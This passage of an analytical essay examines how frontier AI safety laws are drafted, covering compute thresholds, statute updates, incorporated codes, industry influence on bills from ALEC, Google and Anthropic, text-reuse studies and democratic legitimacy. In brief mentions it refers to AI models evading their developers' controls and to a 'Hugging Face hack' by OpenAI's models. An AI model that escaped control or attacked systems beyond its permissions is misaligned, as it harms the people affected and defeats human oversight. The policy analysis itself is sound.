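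Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10^25 cutoff would burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put the leading models at about 10^27. A revenue test would address much of his objection, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

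The choice between the two thresholds also matters less as time passes. In May 2026, CSIS counted about six times as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton 2026) cites projections for 2030 of 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26, a ratio of about one and a half. A lower threshold would cover many more models now, but it would become outdated too.

### Ways to update an enacted law

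The simplest way to correct a threshold is to amend the statute, but each state has to do this separately. The commission revised the Anatomical Gift Act in 1987, and only 26 states adopted the revision, so organ donors' rights depended on which version their state had. A shared deadline can help. In 1998 the commission and the American Law Institute revised the part of the Uniform Commercial Code on secured loans and wrote a single starting date, 1 July 2001, into the text. All 50 states had the new version in force by January 2002. That revision had strong support from lenders, however, and an AI safety amendment may not have similarly influential supporters.

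A California bill usually does not take effect until the January after it passes, unless two thirds of the legislators vote for an urgency clause or the state uses another route, such as its budget (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

Delegation to an agency is faster, because officials can change a definition without a new statute. Under SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, a state agency would have issued yearly regulations from January 2027 to update which models the law covered, subject to a board's approval. If the agency failed to issue its first regulation on time, the original definition would have stayed in force. But an agency can miss deadlines, lack staff who understand the technology, or come under the control of officials who want to exempt the industry. Legislators may also not want to give the power away. Early drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney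 General change the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed this power before they passed the bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

They replaced it with an annual review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the result. These criteria can conflict. For example, a FLOP threshold does well on the first two, but outsiders can't verify a figure that a developer keeps secret.

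The department can only make recommendations, which the legislature may ignore. It also accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish disclosed that the threshold left out most of the year's Claude models. If legislators acted on the January 2027 report during that year's session, a new threshold would ordinarily take effect in January 2028.

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, since the law ends unless they renew it. It also lets them review the evidence before making the rules permanent. This is attractive because early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave the public unprotected, a dilemma described in GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). But an expiry date lets opponents end a law by blocking its renewal. A federal programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 after one senator blocked a quick extension,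 and inspectors lost their authority to enforce its security rules.

A legislature could limit that danger by putting an expiry date on the threshold alone. If legislators then failed to choose a new number, a stricter one could take effect, which would give companies a reason to want the review. The legislature could also let an agency set the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27, which would allow quick changes while keeping the main decision with elected members. Neither measure would help with a specialised model far below that range. To cover such models, the law would need to include a power to designate individual models, like the one the EU AI Office has.

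### Incorporation by reference of a changing code

Engineers solved a similar problem with codes they revise on a regular schedule. Steam boilers used to explode often. In 1905, one explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state soon wrote its own boiler rules, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) completed a code that other states could use. ASME now revises its code every two years. The International Code Council, a private association, publishes a new edition of its model building code every three years. A state can make such a code binding with a sentence in a statute or regulation.

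A law that adopts a building code can refer to one edition or to whatever edition is current. If it names one edition, legislators or officials know exactly what they have approved, but they must act again whenever engineers revise the code. Many places therefore enforce building codes that are years out of date. If the law refers to the current edition, revisions take effect automatically, but this lets a private body change people's legal duties without any public official's approval.

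American courts limit this kind of delegation. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Private bodies may still advise, and in 2025 the Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company estimates how much money is needed, because a federal agency makes the final decision. A federal agency that incorporates a private standard must specify the edition, and later revisions do not apply until the agency approves them.

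State courts apply their own constitutions and can be stricter than federal courts about letting private bodies make law. Pennsylvania used to require doctors to assess injured workers under the latest edition of a guide from the American Medical Association. In *Protz* (2017), the state's supreme court held that the legislature had handed its lawmaking power to the association, and struck down the requirement. The next year, the legislature passed a replacement that named a particular edition. A model AI act that required developers to follow the latest version of a private safety standard could fail in the same way in some states. Having an agency review and adopt each new version is safer but takes longer.

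The rule that drafters lose ownership of an enacted text is less settled for codes that a law only names. Private bodies sell these codes to pay for revisions, and they argue that without copyright they would need more money from industry or government. In *Veeck* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled for a man who had posted the building codes of two small Texas towns online, holding that the text was free to copy as the law of those towns. In 2023 another appeals court let a non-profit group post standards incorporated into federal rules. It ruled that the posting was fair use, an exception to copyright, and did not decide whether the standards had lost their copyright. The private bodies had shown little evidence of lost sales, although the standards had been online for years.

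Copyright is probably a manageable problem for AI, since a government could pay for a standard and publish it for free. The lack of a mature code is harder to fix. Boiler engineers could measure the strength of steel and had decades of accidents to study, whereas AI developers still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's code of practice is an early attempt at such a code. Whoever writes an American one will need people who have trained and tested frontier models, and most of them work for the companies the code would regulate.

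## Industry influence over who writes the text

Most of the people who understand frontier models in detail work for companies that would have to obey an AI safety law. A drafter who asks them how a model behaves may also get suggestions about which duties to leave out. This creates a risk of capture, in which the interests a rule should govern control its content. In *Virtuous Capture*, Wansley (2019) applies the term to an agency that serves the powerful firms it regulates instead of the public. Capture can also happen before any agency exists, while the statute is being written. Even an honest agency would then have to enforce terms that the companies chose.

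### A model of private legislatures

Schwartz and Scott, in *The political economy of private legislatures* (1995), studied how interest groups could shape texts inside the American Law Institute and the Uniform Law Commission. They called both bodies private legislatures because the members debate and vote on texts much as elected legislators do. Lawyers had long treated the members as disinterested experts, and so had criticised individual acts but paid little attention to the procedures that produced them. Schwartz and Scott assumed that a text depends on those procedures as well as on what the participants want.

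Reporters and committee members know the subject well and, in the model, want reform more than the average member does. Ordinary members vote on the text but know much less about it. In the 1990s the institute met for a week each year and spent no more than a day and a half on any one subject. Interest groups know how a proposal would affect them and lobby for a version that suits them.

An example much simpler than the published model shows why members who are unsure what a proposal will do may prefer existing law. Suppose every possible law is a point between 0 and 1. A typical member wants the law to be at 0.5, but it is now at 0.2. If the member's dissatisfaction is the square of the law's distance from 0.5, the existing law scores 0.09. A committee then proposes a text that it expects to move the law to 0.5. A member who fears that the result is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 expects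 a dissatisfaction of 0.16, and should vote to keep the existing law despite disliking it. If the member thought the committee could be wrong by only 0.2 in either direction, the expected dissatisfaction would be 0.04 and the proposal would pass.

Schwartz and Scott predicted that private legislatures would reject most major reforms, and that the precision of the texts they did adopt would depend on the groups involved. A single dominant interest group wants precise rules, such as a ten-day limit for rejecting faulty goods, because they leave judges little room to undo what it has won. Reformers who cannot get a precise rule past the members settle for a vague standard, such as "a reasonable time", and leave the courts to decide what it means. When strong groups compete, they block each other, and the legislature either adopts vague standards or keeps the existing law.

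They held these conclusions tentatively, since their evidence was mostly anecdote and impression and came from business law. They also limited the conclusions to subjects that involve a choice between values and matter enough to attract interest groups. On technical subjects, where people agree on the values and nobody stands to win or lose much, they thought the commission was useful to state legislatures. AI safety is a subject of the first kind, because a safety act imposes costs on developers to protect other people.

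### The failed revision of the sales article

Most of the test cases came from the Uniform Commercial Code. Academic reformers dominated the drafting of the original article on sales, while the main interest groups largely stayed out. The resulting article relied heavily on vague standards. Banks had much more influence on the later revision of the articles on cheques and bank deposits, which contain detailed rules. Lenders had similar influence on the 1998 revision of the article on secured loans.

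The revision of the sales article took fourteen years and involved consumer advocates, sellers of goods, and software and information companies. The American Law Institute approved the amendments in May 2001, but the Uniform Law Commission rejected them on 13 August by 89 votes to 53. Scott, in *The Rise and Fall of Article 2*, argues that uniform laws succeed when the parties often change places. A merchant who buys today may sell tomorrow, so wants a rule that is fair to both sides. A consumer who buys software will probably never sell any, so each side tries to win as much as it can. The commission approved a revision the following year, but no state enacted it.

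The deadlock fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Schwartz and Scott expected competing groups to produce either vague standards or no change, so only a precise new sales law would have contradicted them. They also treated the two drafting bodies as the same kind of institution, but the institute approved a text that the commission rejected three months later.

In *Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"*, Mooney sympathised with many of Scott's conclusions about the sales article but doubted the model. He drew on an earlier critique by Peter Alces and David Frisch, who disputed several of the model's assumptions. They argued that the commission considers balance and geography as well as expertise when it picks a drafting committee, and that ordinary members receive position papers and debate at length, so they do not depend entirely on the committee. They also argued that committee members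 may favour revision simply because they want better law, and that Scott had offered no evidence that these members represented groups with a stake in revision. Finally, they questioned whether elected legislatures are any better informed about what interest groups want.

Alces and Frisch also disagreed with Scott about vote trading. An elected legislator can support a colleague's bill in return for help with another, which lets a group give way on one subject and win on a second. Scott considered this an advantage that private legislatures lack. Alces and Frisch questioned both whether it is an advantage and whether private legislatures lack it.

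In *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures*, Schwartz defends the model by pointing out that no critic had found an error in its mathematics or offered a rival theory that predicted as much. The model had correctly implied that the revised article on secured loans would contain mainly precise rules. It had also implied that the institute's Restatement on product liability would choose standards so empty that they left the law unchanged. Schwartz adds that he and Scott had never proposed abolishing the two bodies, but wanted them to return to subjects on which society agrees about the values and lawyers' expertise is enough.

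A correct forecast doesn't show why lenders get precise rules, however. They may dominate the committee, or lending may work badly without precision. Schwartz and Scott's evidence cannot easily separate the two explanations, though the aircraft finance treaty's drafters kept its wording clear for the second reason.

Scott's point about changing places is more useful for AI. Someone hurt in an AI-assisted attack is unlikely ever to develop a frontier AI system, so developers and the public have lasting differences over how strict the law should be. If developers are the only organised group at the drafting meetings, the model predicts precise rules that favour them. If safety groups also attend in strength, it predicts vague duties of "reasonable care" or no text at all. The institute's AI liability project includes both company staff and civil-society groups, so vague standards are the more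 likely result there.

### Laws that interest groups draft for themselves

Some drafting bodies do not claim to be neutral. Orbach, in *Invisible Lawmaking*, distinguishes organisations such as the American Law Institute, which he calls apolitical, from the legislative arms of interest groups. The film industry's trade association, which is in the second group, wrote a model law that made it a crime to record a film in a cinema with a camcorder and set harsh prison terms. Congress, 41 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico adopted it.

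Few uniform acts have done as well, and the lack of opposition probably explains much of the difference. People who copy films illegally have no trade association. The law cost cinemas very little, and the public paid to prosecute and imprison offenders. A legislator who heard only from film companies might reasonably have concluded that nobody objected.

ALEC, the council of state legislators and companies, works on a larger scale. It has claimed that legislators introduce close to 1,000 bills a year based at least partly on its models, and that on average, 20 per cent of them become law. Its 2009 scorecard counted 826 bills introduced and 115 enacted, or 14 per cent. ALEC had an interest in advertising its success, and Orbach warns that there is no reliable data on such groups because they disclose information selectively. The figures also don't show how many of those legislators would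 have written a similar bill anyway.

ALEC has defended its model bills by saying that, like those of the Uniform Law Commission and the American Bar Association, they are ideas a legislature can take, modify or reject. Orbach replies that an interest group writes a bill to advance its own cause and then lobbies for it, so any benefit to the public is a coincidence. This slightly overstates the difference, since uniform law commissioners also have a duty to promote their acts. But the commission publishes its drafts and lets opponents attend its meetings.

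A company may also want more regulation. The federal tobacco law of 2009 gave the government new powers over cigarettes while protecting some of Philip Morris's interests. Orbach reports that a former executive of Lorillard, a rival firm, called it the Marlboro Act, after Philip Morris's best-known brand. A company's support for a safety law is therefore weak evidence of whether the law is good or bad.

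In a 2014 article, *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators rely more on ALEC's texts when they have little time, staff or experience. A part-time legislator with no policy adviser cannot easily write a bill on insurance or energy, and ALEC supplies one with supporting research and arguments. AI is at least as hard a subject, so the same legislators will probably need the most help with it.

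### How researchers measure copying

Software can find shared wording (text reuse) across thousands of bills. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) used this method on 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions. The bills were introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 in Congress and 1,564 in the states.

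The team split each text into sentences and ignored any shorter than ten words. The software then scored each pair of sentences by how many characters it would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other. For example, turning one 100-character sentence into another that differs in 20 characters takes 20 deletions and 20 insertions. Those 40 changes are a fifth of the pair's 200 characters, so the sentences are 80 per cent similar. When the sentences differed in length, the software compared the shorter one with the best-matching stretch of the longer one. The team called a bill highly similar to a model text if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match of at least 80 per cent in the bill.

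Of the three model texts tested, one came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil rights organisation, one came from ALEC, and one reportedly came from Workday, which sells software for managing employees.

| Model text | Similar bills, 2023 | Similar bills, 2024 | Similar bills, January to mid-April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
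| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The total is at most 25 bills, or 1.4 per cent of the sample. Five of the twelve that resembled the Lawyers' Committee's text were in Congress, including the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which followed the model almost sentence by sentence but left out its part on data security. All the bills that resembled Workday's text were in the states. The news site The Record had exposed that text in 2024, after finding similar language in six state bills, and Pham and colleagues think the publicity and the campaign that followed may partly explain the later decline. The 2025 figure covers only three and a half months, although most legislatures introduce many of their bills early in the year.

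A match does not show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its text in December 2023, yet four bills introduced that year resemble it. The study used the latest version of each bill, so sponsors may have added the language after the release, but the committee may also have borrowed from earlier bills. Utah, one of the four states with an ALEC match, passed an AI law in March 2024, and ALEC finalised its model that August, so ALEC may have copied some language from Utah.

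The software also misses paraphrases, and it does not flag a bill that copies nine sentences. Connecticut's SB 2, one of the six bills that The Record linked to Workday, fell below the cutoff, while an Oklahoma bill that The Record had not listed met it. The team cut the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words down to the passages near AI keywords, keeping an average of 23 per cent of their text. It also left out budget bills and Puerto Rico's bills, most of which are in Spanish. Adding "not" to a long sentence can reverse its effect but barely changes its score.

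These gaps matter because a company may need to get only one sentence into a law. A short exemption can determine which products the law covers, and a search for ten matching sentences would miss it.

### Google and the chatbot bills of 2026

In 2026, state legislators were writing rules for chatbots, prompted partly by reports of harm to children. Gluck and Fryc (2026), who track the subject for the Future of Privacy Forum, counted 98 such bills in 34 states. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March that bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho closely resembled a new Oregon law but added protections for companies.

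All of the bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have left Google and Meta products uncovered. They limited who could sue, in some cases to the state's attorney general. They also applied the rules on children only when a company knew, with a certain degree of certainty, that the user was a minor. Critics feared that a company could avoid those rules by not finding out users' ages, especially when users had no account.

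Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Neither the company nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who had written the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with legislators. His group objected to the knowledge requirement in Hawaii's bill, which it thought could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users. Bagchi said there was no way to verify that a user was a minor without invading privacy. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused technology lobbyists of supplying full bill texts and then using other organisations to imitate local support.

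The available evidence shows that Google influenced the bills but not that it wrote them. All six followed the Oregon law, which partly explains their similarity without implicating Google. The first published version of the Hawaii bill (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026) already disclaimed any right for individuals to sue and protected a model's developer from liability for another company's chatbot. Aidgentic, a small firm that builds on other companies' models, opposed the bill because it put the duties on firms like itself, which cannot change the underlying model.

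Google's testimony on a Hawaii bill is public in the file for a Senate hearing on 10 February. The file opens with the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Google asked senators to exclude AI features inside other products, such as Google Maps and the Gemini assistant in Google Docs. It wanted reminders every three hours, instead of every hour, that the user is talking to a machine, to match laws in California and New York. It also asked senators to delete a provision that, in its view, let individuals sue. The senators' report, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388*, lists Google as a supporter of the bill.

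Google did not get everything it asked for. Negotiators from the two chambers rewrote the bill in April, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026).

| Google's request | Text the negotiators agreed |
|---|---|
| Leave out AI features inside other products | Covers only "AI companions" designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship |
| Reminders every three hours | Reminders every hour if the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, that the user is a minor |
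| Leave out people without an account | Replaces "account holder" with "user" throughout |
| One year to prepare | Takes effect on approval |

The negotiators removed the three-hour interval from Hawaii's SB 3001. The bill's definition of an AI companion probably helps Google more than the exemption would have, since it may exclude a general-purpose chatbot as well as the assistant in Google Docs. Even so, industry was not united behind the bill. In *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*, Bos (2026) wrote for the trade group NetChoice that parts of it went too far. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

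By the time Colorado's governor signed the bill on 29 May 2026, its protections for companies had changed considerably. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the law requires operators to estimate the age of all users, with or without an account. A company can no longer avoid the rules on children by not asking users' ages. The health advocacy group Healthier Colorado welcomed the result in *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026).

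The exemption for features inside other software lasted longer. In May a Senate committee adopted a version that left out features of social media platforms and anything designed for emotional companionship, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*. This version would still have exempted Google Docs, but not a chatbot inside Instagram. Senators amended the bill again three days later, and the official summary of the final law lists no exemptions, so it is unclear how much of this one survived.

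Google may not need an explicit exemption from Colorado's law, which covers a service that "primarily simulates human conversation". That wording was already in the bill as introduced. The main function of a document editor with an AI assistant is arguably something else. Eichen and Leong found that Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had adopted similar definitions, and consider these the broadest of the state approaches. Courts or attorneys general will have to decide whether "primarily" applies to the whole product or to the assistant alone.

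### The consumer groups' bill

Consumer groups had published a competing text in January 2026. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) drafted the *People-First Chatbot Bill* for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. It covers every system that simulates conversation, for users of any age, and requires a reminder that the chatbot is not human, given at the start, every hour and whenever someone asks. Individuals could sue over breaches of the privacy and disclosure rules. The provider would also be liable for any injury its chatbot caused, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care.

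The two approaches differ most over who pays for a mistake. Under Hawaii's first draft, the developer of a model was not liable for harm caused by another company's chatbot built on it. The consumer groups define a provider as anyone who creates or distributes a chatbot, so an injured user could sue both companies. This makes compensation easier to obtain, but it also strengthens Aidgentic's complaint, because a small firm could have to pay for a fault in a model it cannot inspect, unless it could recover the money from the developer.

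The consumer groups' text also serves an interest, and it applies very widely. A shop with an automated help window would have to assess that window for risks every month. But the drafters put their names and email addresses on the second page and listed the organisations that endorsed the bill. They also reused language from existing statutes where they could, so text-reuse software might match their bill to laws they had no part in writing.

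### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic representatives took a confidential draft bill to members of Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

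Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also have overridden some state AI laws.

The casualty and damage figures in Anthropic's draft resemble those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the dangers a developer must plan for. Anthropic's draft also uses them to limit when the government may act. A text-reuse search could therefore find a close match where the two texts differ most. The limit is high enough that an incident the size of the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's models would probably not have justified blocking a model under the draft.

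Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the company's draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and fears that a weak federal law would close off a stronger one later. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group thought an earlier draft by the same two legislators did too little about advanced AI.

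A serious argument for requiring evidence of a grave and imminent danger is that it makes abuse harder. A government that could stop any model on vague safety grounds might use the power to punish a company it disliked or to protect a competitor. But a law could guard against abuse in other ways, for example by allowing a short suspension on weaker evidence and requiring stronger evidence for a longer one.

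Anthropic first defended the text. A spokesperson said it put into statutory form the sensible policies the company had promoted openly since June. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, and other journalists reported that safety advocates were angry. After these reports, the company conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

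In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for the legislative text. He said he had not read it and thought his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). If his account is right, the offices acted much like the state legislators Hertel-Fernandez studied in turning to a company for text they could not easily write themselves.

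Anthropic also recommends a lower computation threshold that it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors', so self-interest does not fully explain its record. But a company can sincerely want regulation and still draft the version easiest for it to comply with. Its lawyers know which duties would be expensive, and they choose the wording with nobody from the other side present.

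### Using developers' knowledge without giving them control

Google's testimony in Hawaii mixed information with requests. Google told senators that its products give no response once they detect a prohibited prompt or output, and that one proposed duty therefore repeated another and was not technically feasible. Legislators needed to know that, and an independent engineer could check it. But whether the assistant in Google Docs should carry warnings depends on how much inconvenience to users and cost to Google is worth accepting for some extra protection, and Google has no special authority on that.

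Companies can present a preference as a technical limit. Google said the bill's requirements could work only for logged-in users, but an hourly reminder does not require an account, and Colorado has now imposed duties towards users without one. Estimating a visitor's age is harder without an account. Operators' experience after the law takes effect in January 2027 should show whether Google was partly right.

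Public officials can also provide useful expertise. Hawaii's attorney general, who has no stake in the industry, warned that the bill did not define "statements that simulate emotional dependence" and that banning them might violate the right to free speech. Colorado's law contains almost the same phrase, so the same weakness could lead to a lawsuit against it.

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. A legislature could require sponsors to state who supplied a bill's text and to publish any amendments that outsiders requested. Because Hawaii posts testimony, anyone can compare Google's requests with the final bill. The Workday case suggests that exposure may discourage copying, although nine bills are too few to be sure. Disclosure does less about private conversations, and Anthropic's draft became public only because someone leaked it. A busy legislator may also know who wrote a bill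 and introduce it anyway because no other draft is available.

A balanced drafting committee would have developers, safety researchers and consumer groups negotiate the text before it is final. This is likely to be slow and may fail. Opposed groups negotiated over the sales article for fourteen years, only for the result to be rejected, and a frontier AI text could be obsolete long before that much time had passed. A committee would do better if companies could speak and submit evidence but not vote, like observers at the Uniform Law Commission, and if a majority could settle disputes. Even then, developers could lobby against the finished text in every state.

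Wansley proposes using interest groups instead of excluding them. He argues that where powerful firms block a justified regulation, lawmakers may do best to create or strengthen groups that will profit from it in the long run. AI auditors could become such a group. A law that required audits would give auditing firms a reason to defend the requirement and lobby for thorough audits. But auditors who depend on developers for work also have a reason to be lenient. Although Anthropic's draft rules out payment by result, a developer could still hire a more agreeable evaluator next time. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself and collecting their fees from developers.

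Legislatures also need their own staff who can tell a technical limit from a company's preference. In its testimony, the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs asked for money to hire a technologist who would explain to its lawyers how AI systems work and help them draft subpoenas. A technologist could also help legislators draft the bill, and would cost far less than the lobbying staff of a single large AI company.

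## Whether expert drafting is democratically legitimate

Even a drafting committee free of company influence would be unelected. Political scientists who study the European Union, where unelected officials write much of the law, have developed a way to judge such rules. Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of a rule's authority. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part in making the rule, directly or through representatives, and output legitimacy comes from the rule working well. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued for adding throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between was open, fair and accountable.

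Scholars often assume that good results can offset weak participation, and that citizens' approval can excuse bad results. Schmidt and Wood (2019) argue in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that a bad process can discredit both participation and results, but a good one cannot make up for weak participation or bad results.

Expert drafters tend to rely on results for their legitimacy, but no one can tell for years whether a frontier AI law works. If the chance of a disaster were 2 per cent a year, then even without a law there would be about a 90 per cent chance of five years without one. At first, the legitimacy of such a law has to rest on who took part in making it and how.

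The two main American drafting bodies differ in whether they claim to be representative. The founders of the American Law Institute wanted to keep lawmaking away from politics and the populace, according to Snyder's *Private Lawmaking*, so the institute never set out to be representative. The Uniform Law Commission says in *About Us* that its statutes are representative of state experience because every state appoints members. But the members must all be lawyers, and Snyder concludes that private lawmaking is representative only haphazardly.

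### The defence from enactment

Defenders of model legislation argue that experts only propose a text, which an elected legislature can read, amend or reject. If the legislature passes it, they argue, its authority comes from that vote, whoever wrote the first draft. The commission stresses that it "can only propose". In *Comments at 1997 AALS Annual Meeting*, White (1997), a law professor who had been the reporter for one article of the Uniform Commercial Code, likewise said that the commissioners' vote does not make anything law anywhere.

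Drafters often do more than propose bills. Orbach describes Gary Marbut, a Montana campaigner who drafted a Firearms Freedom Act that legislators introduced in 30 states and passed in eight. Marbut also founded a political organisation "to get the right candidates elected". A legislature's approval gives a bill less democratic legitimacy if the drafter helped elect the legislators. AI investors and executives now fund campaign groups too.

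The need to get model laws enacted restrains their drafters. White explains that commissioners have to guess how 50 legislatures will react, and that they once cancelled a plan to replace three articles of the code because bankers would have blocked it. But drafters who anticipate legislatures' reactions respond to lobbying power as well as to voters. When car manufacturers and dealers threatened to fight the revised sales article in the states, White expected the commissioners to take notice, guessing that one Illinois car dealer had more power than all the law professors in the room.

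Many legislators also have little help reading what they vote on. The average member of Congress has 36.7 staff, the average state legislator has 4.4, and the average member of a part-time legislature has 1.7, according to State Innovation Exchange's *The State of State Legislatures*. In 2021 the average state legislature received 3,036 bills and enacted 644.

*Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, by Hansen, Jansa and Gray, examines the effect of these limits on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. It uses cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in two bills. Scores range from 0 for bills with no words in common to 1 for bills with the same words in the same proportions. Legislatures with fewer resources copied more from states that had acted earlier, most likely because they lacked money for staff.

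Route Fifty (2022) reported on a study suggesting that states that copy more when writing a law may have less success with the policy. But copying may not be the cause, since a state that can't afford staff to adapt a law may also be unable to afford staff to carry it out.

Defenders reply that legislators have always relied on other people's drafts. Some legislators said this in a 2019 investigation of copied bills by the Center for Public Integrity and two newspapers, and added that outside groups have time to study a bill's effects. A few were unsure who had written the bills they promoted. The Uniform Law Commission says it provides services that most states could not otherwise afford. If a part-time legislature's realistic alternative is a lobbyist's private draft, a public expert draft is clearly better. But defenders who argue this concede that the legislature may not be able to judge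 the text for itself.

The defence is stronger for the first frontier AI laws than for later copies, because California and New York, which legislated early, had more people to read the bills than most of the states that might copy them. According to NCSL, the state legislatures' national association, New York and California employ the most legislative staff and South Dakota employs the fewest.

### When a legislature cannot easily change the text

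Capitol Weekly notes that the commission urges legislatures to adopt its uniform acts exactly as written. The commission fears the outcome White describes, in which an act passes in 20 states and then stalls, leaving the country with two versions of the law indefinitely. A legislator who proposes an improvement may therefore be told that it would damage uniformity, whatever its merits.

States have resisted this pressure, even on dry subjects. A 1990 revision of the Uniform Commercial Code encouraged banks to stop returning used cheques to their customers. Hillebrand (1997) reports in *The Uniform Commercial Code Drafting Process* that California, Colorado and Washington responded by requiring banks to provide two free copies of cheques per statement on request, and West Virginia required 18 a year. Hillebrand, a lawyer for the advocacy group Consumers Union, thought the drafters might have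 avoided these differences by paying more attention to consumers.

The legislators had outside help. Hillebrand analysed the revision at the request of legislative staff, and White says she held it up in California for more than a year. He adds that Edward Rubin, a law professor at Berkeley, delayed it in several states just by writing letters. White took this as a sign of how few people cared whether the revision passed. It also suggests that a legislature can use its power to amend if someone who understands the text points out the problem.

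A legislature's power to reject or change a model act means less when another government makes funding conditional on adopting its wording, as Congress did with the child support act that Idaho at first rejected.

A legislature usually cannot amend a treaty. The British Parliament cannot alter a treaty's text, and the government can ratify without a vote in favour. The House of Commons can only vote to delay ratification, for 21 sitting days at a time. The US Senate can attach conditions, but other countries need not accept them.

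Defenders point out that elected governments often take part in the negotiations, and that a parliament may have to pass a domestic law before the treaty affects anyone's rights. This is a fair answer for a country that sent capable delegates, but a weaker one for a small state invited to join a finished treaty, especially if members restrict trade with countries that stay out.

Snyder suggests that competition may justify private lawmaking better than representation does. Ten men, nearly all from banks or banking associations, wrote the standard rules for letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay a seller. Traders who dislike those rules can write others into their contracts, but someone injured in an AI-assisted attack has no such choice. Drafts can still compete for legislators' support, as the chatbot bills backed by industry and by consumer groups did in 2026. But Snyder notes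 that wealthy groups seem to do better when lawmaking is spread over many years or many states, as it would be with a model AI act.

### Deference to experts who disagree

Legislators can reasonably defer to engineers on how much weight a steel beam will bear because engineers agree, but AI specialists and forecasters disagree about how dangerous AI is. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

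Drafters' differing estimates of the risk of disaster can decide whether a rule looks worthwhile. Suppose a precaution costs developers $1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a disaster that would do $100 billion in damage. It pays for itself if the chance without it is above 2 per cent. A drafter who believes that chance is 4 per cent expects the rule to prevent $2 billion of damage a year, while one who believes it is 1 per cent expects it to prevent only $500 million. Whoever appoints the drafters may therefore unintentionally determine whether the rule is judged worthwhile.

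Two experts who accepted the 1 per cent figure could still disagree about the precaution. One might want the public to pay extra for protection against a catastrophe, because nobody can compensate the dead. The other might care more about medical advances that the rule would delay. Knowing how to train an AI model does not make either of them a better judge of how much risk other people should bear.

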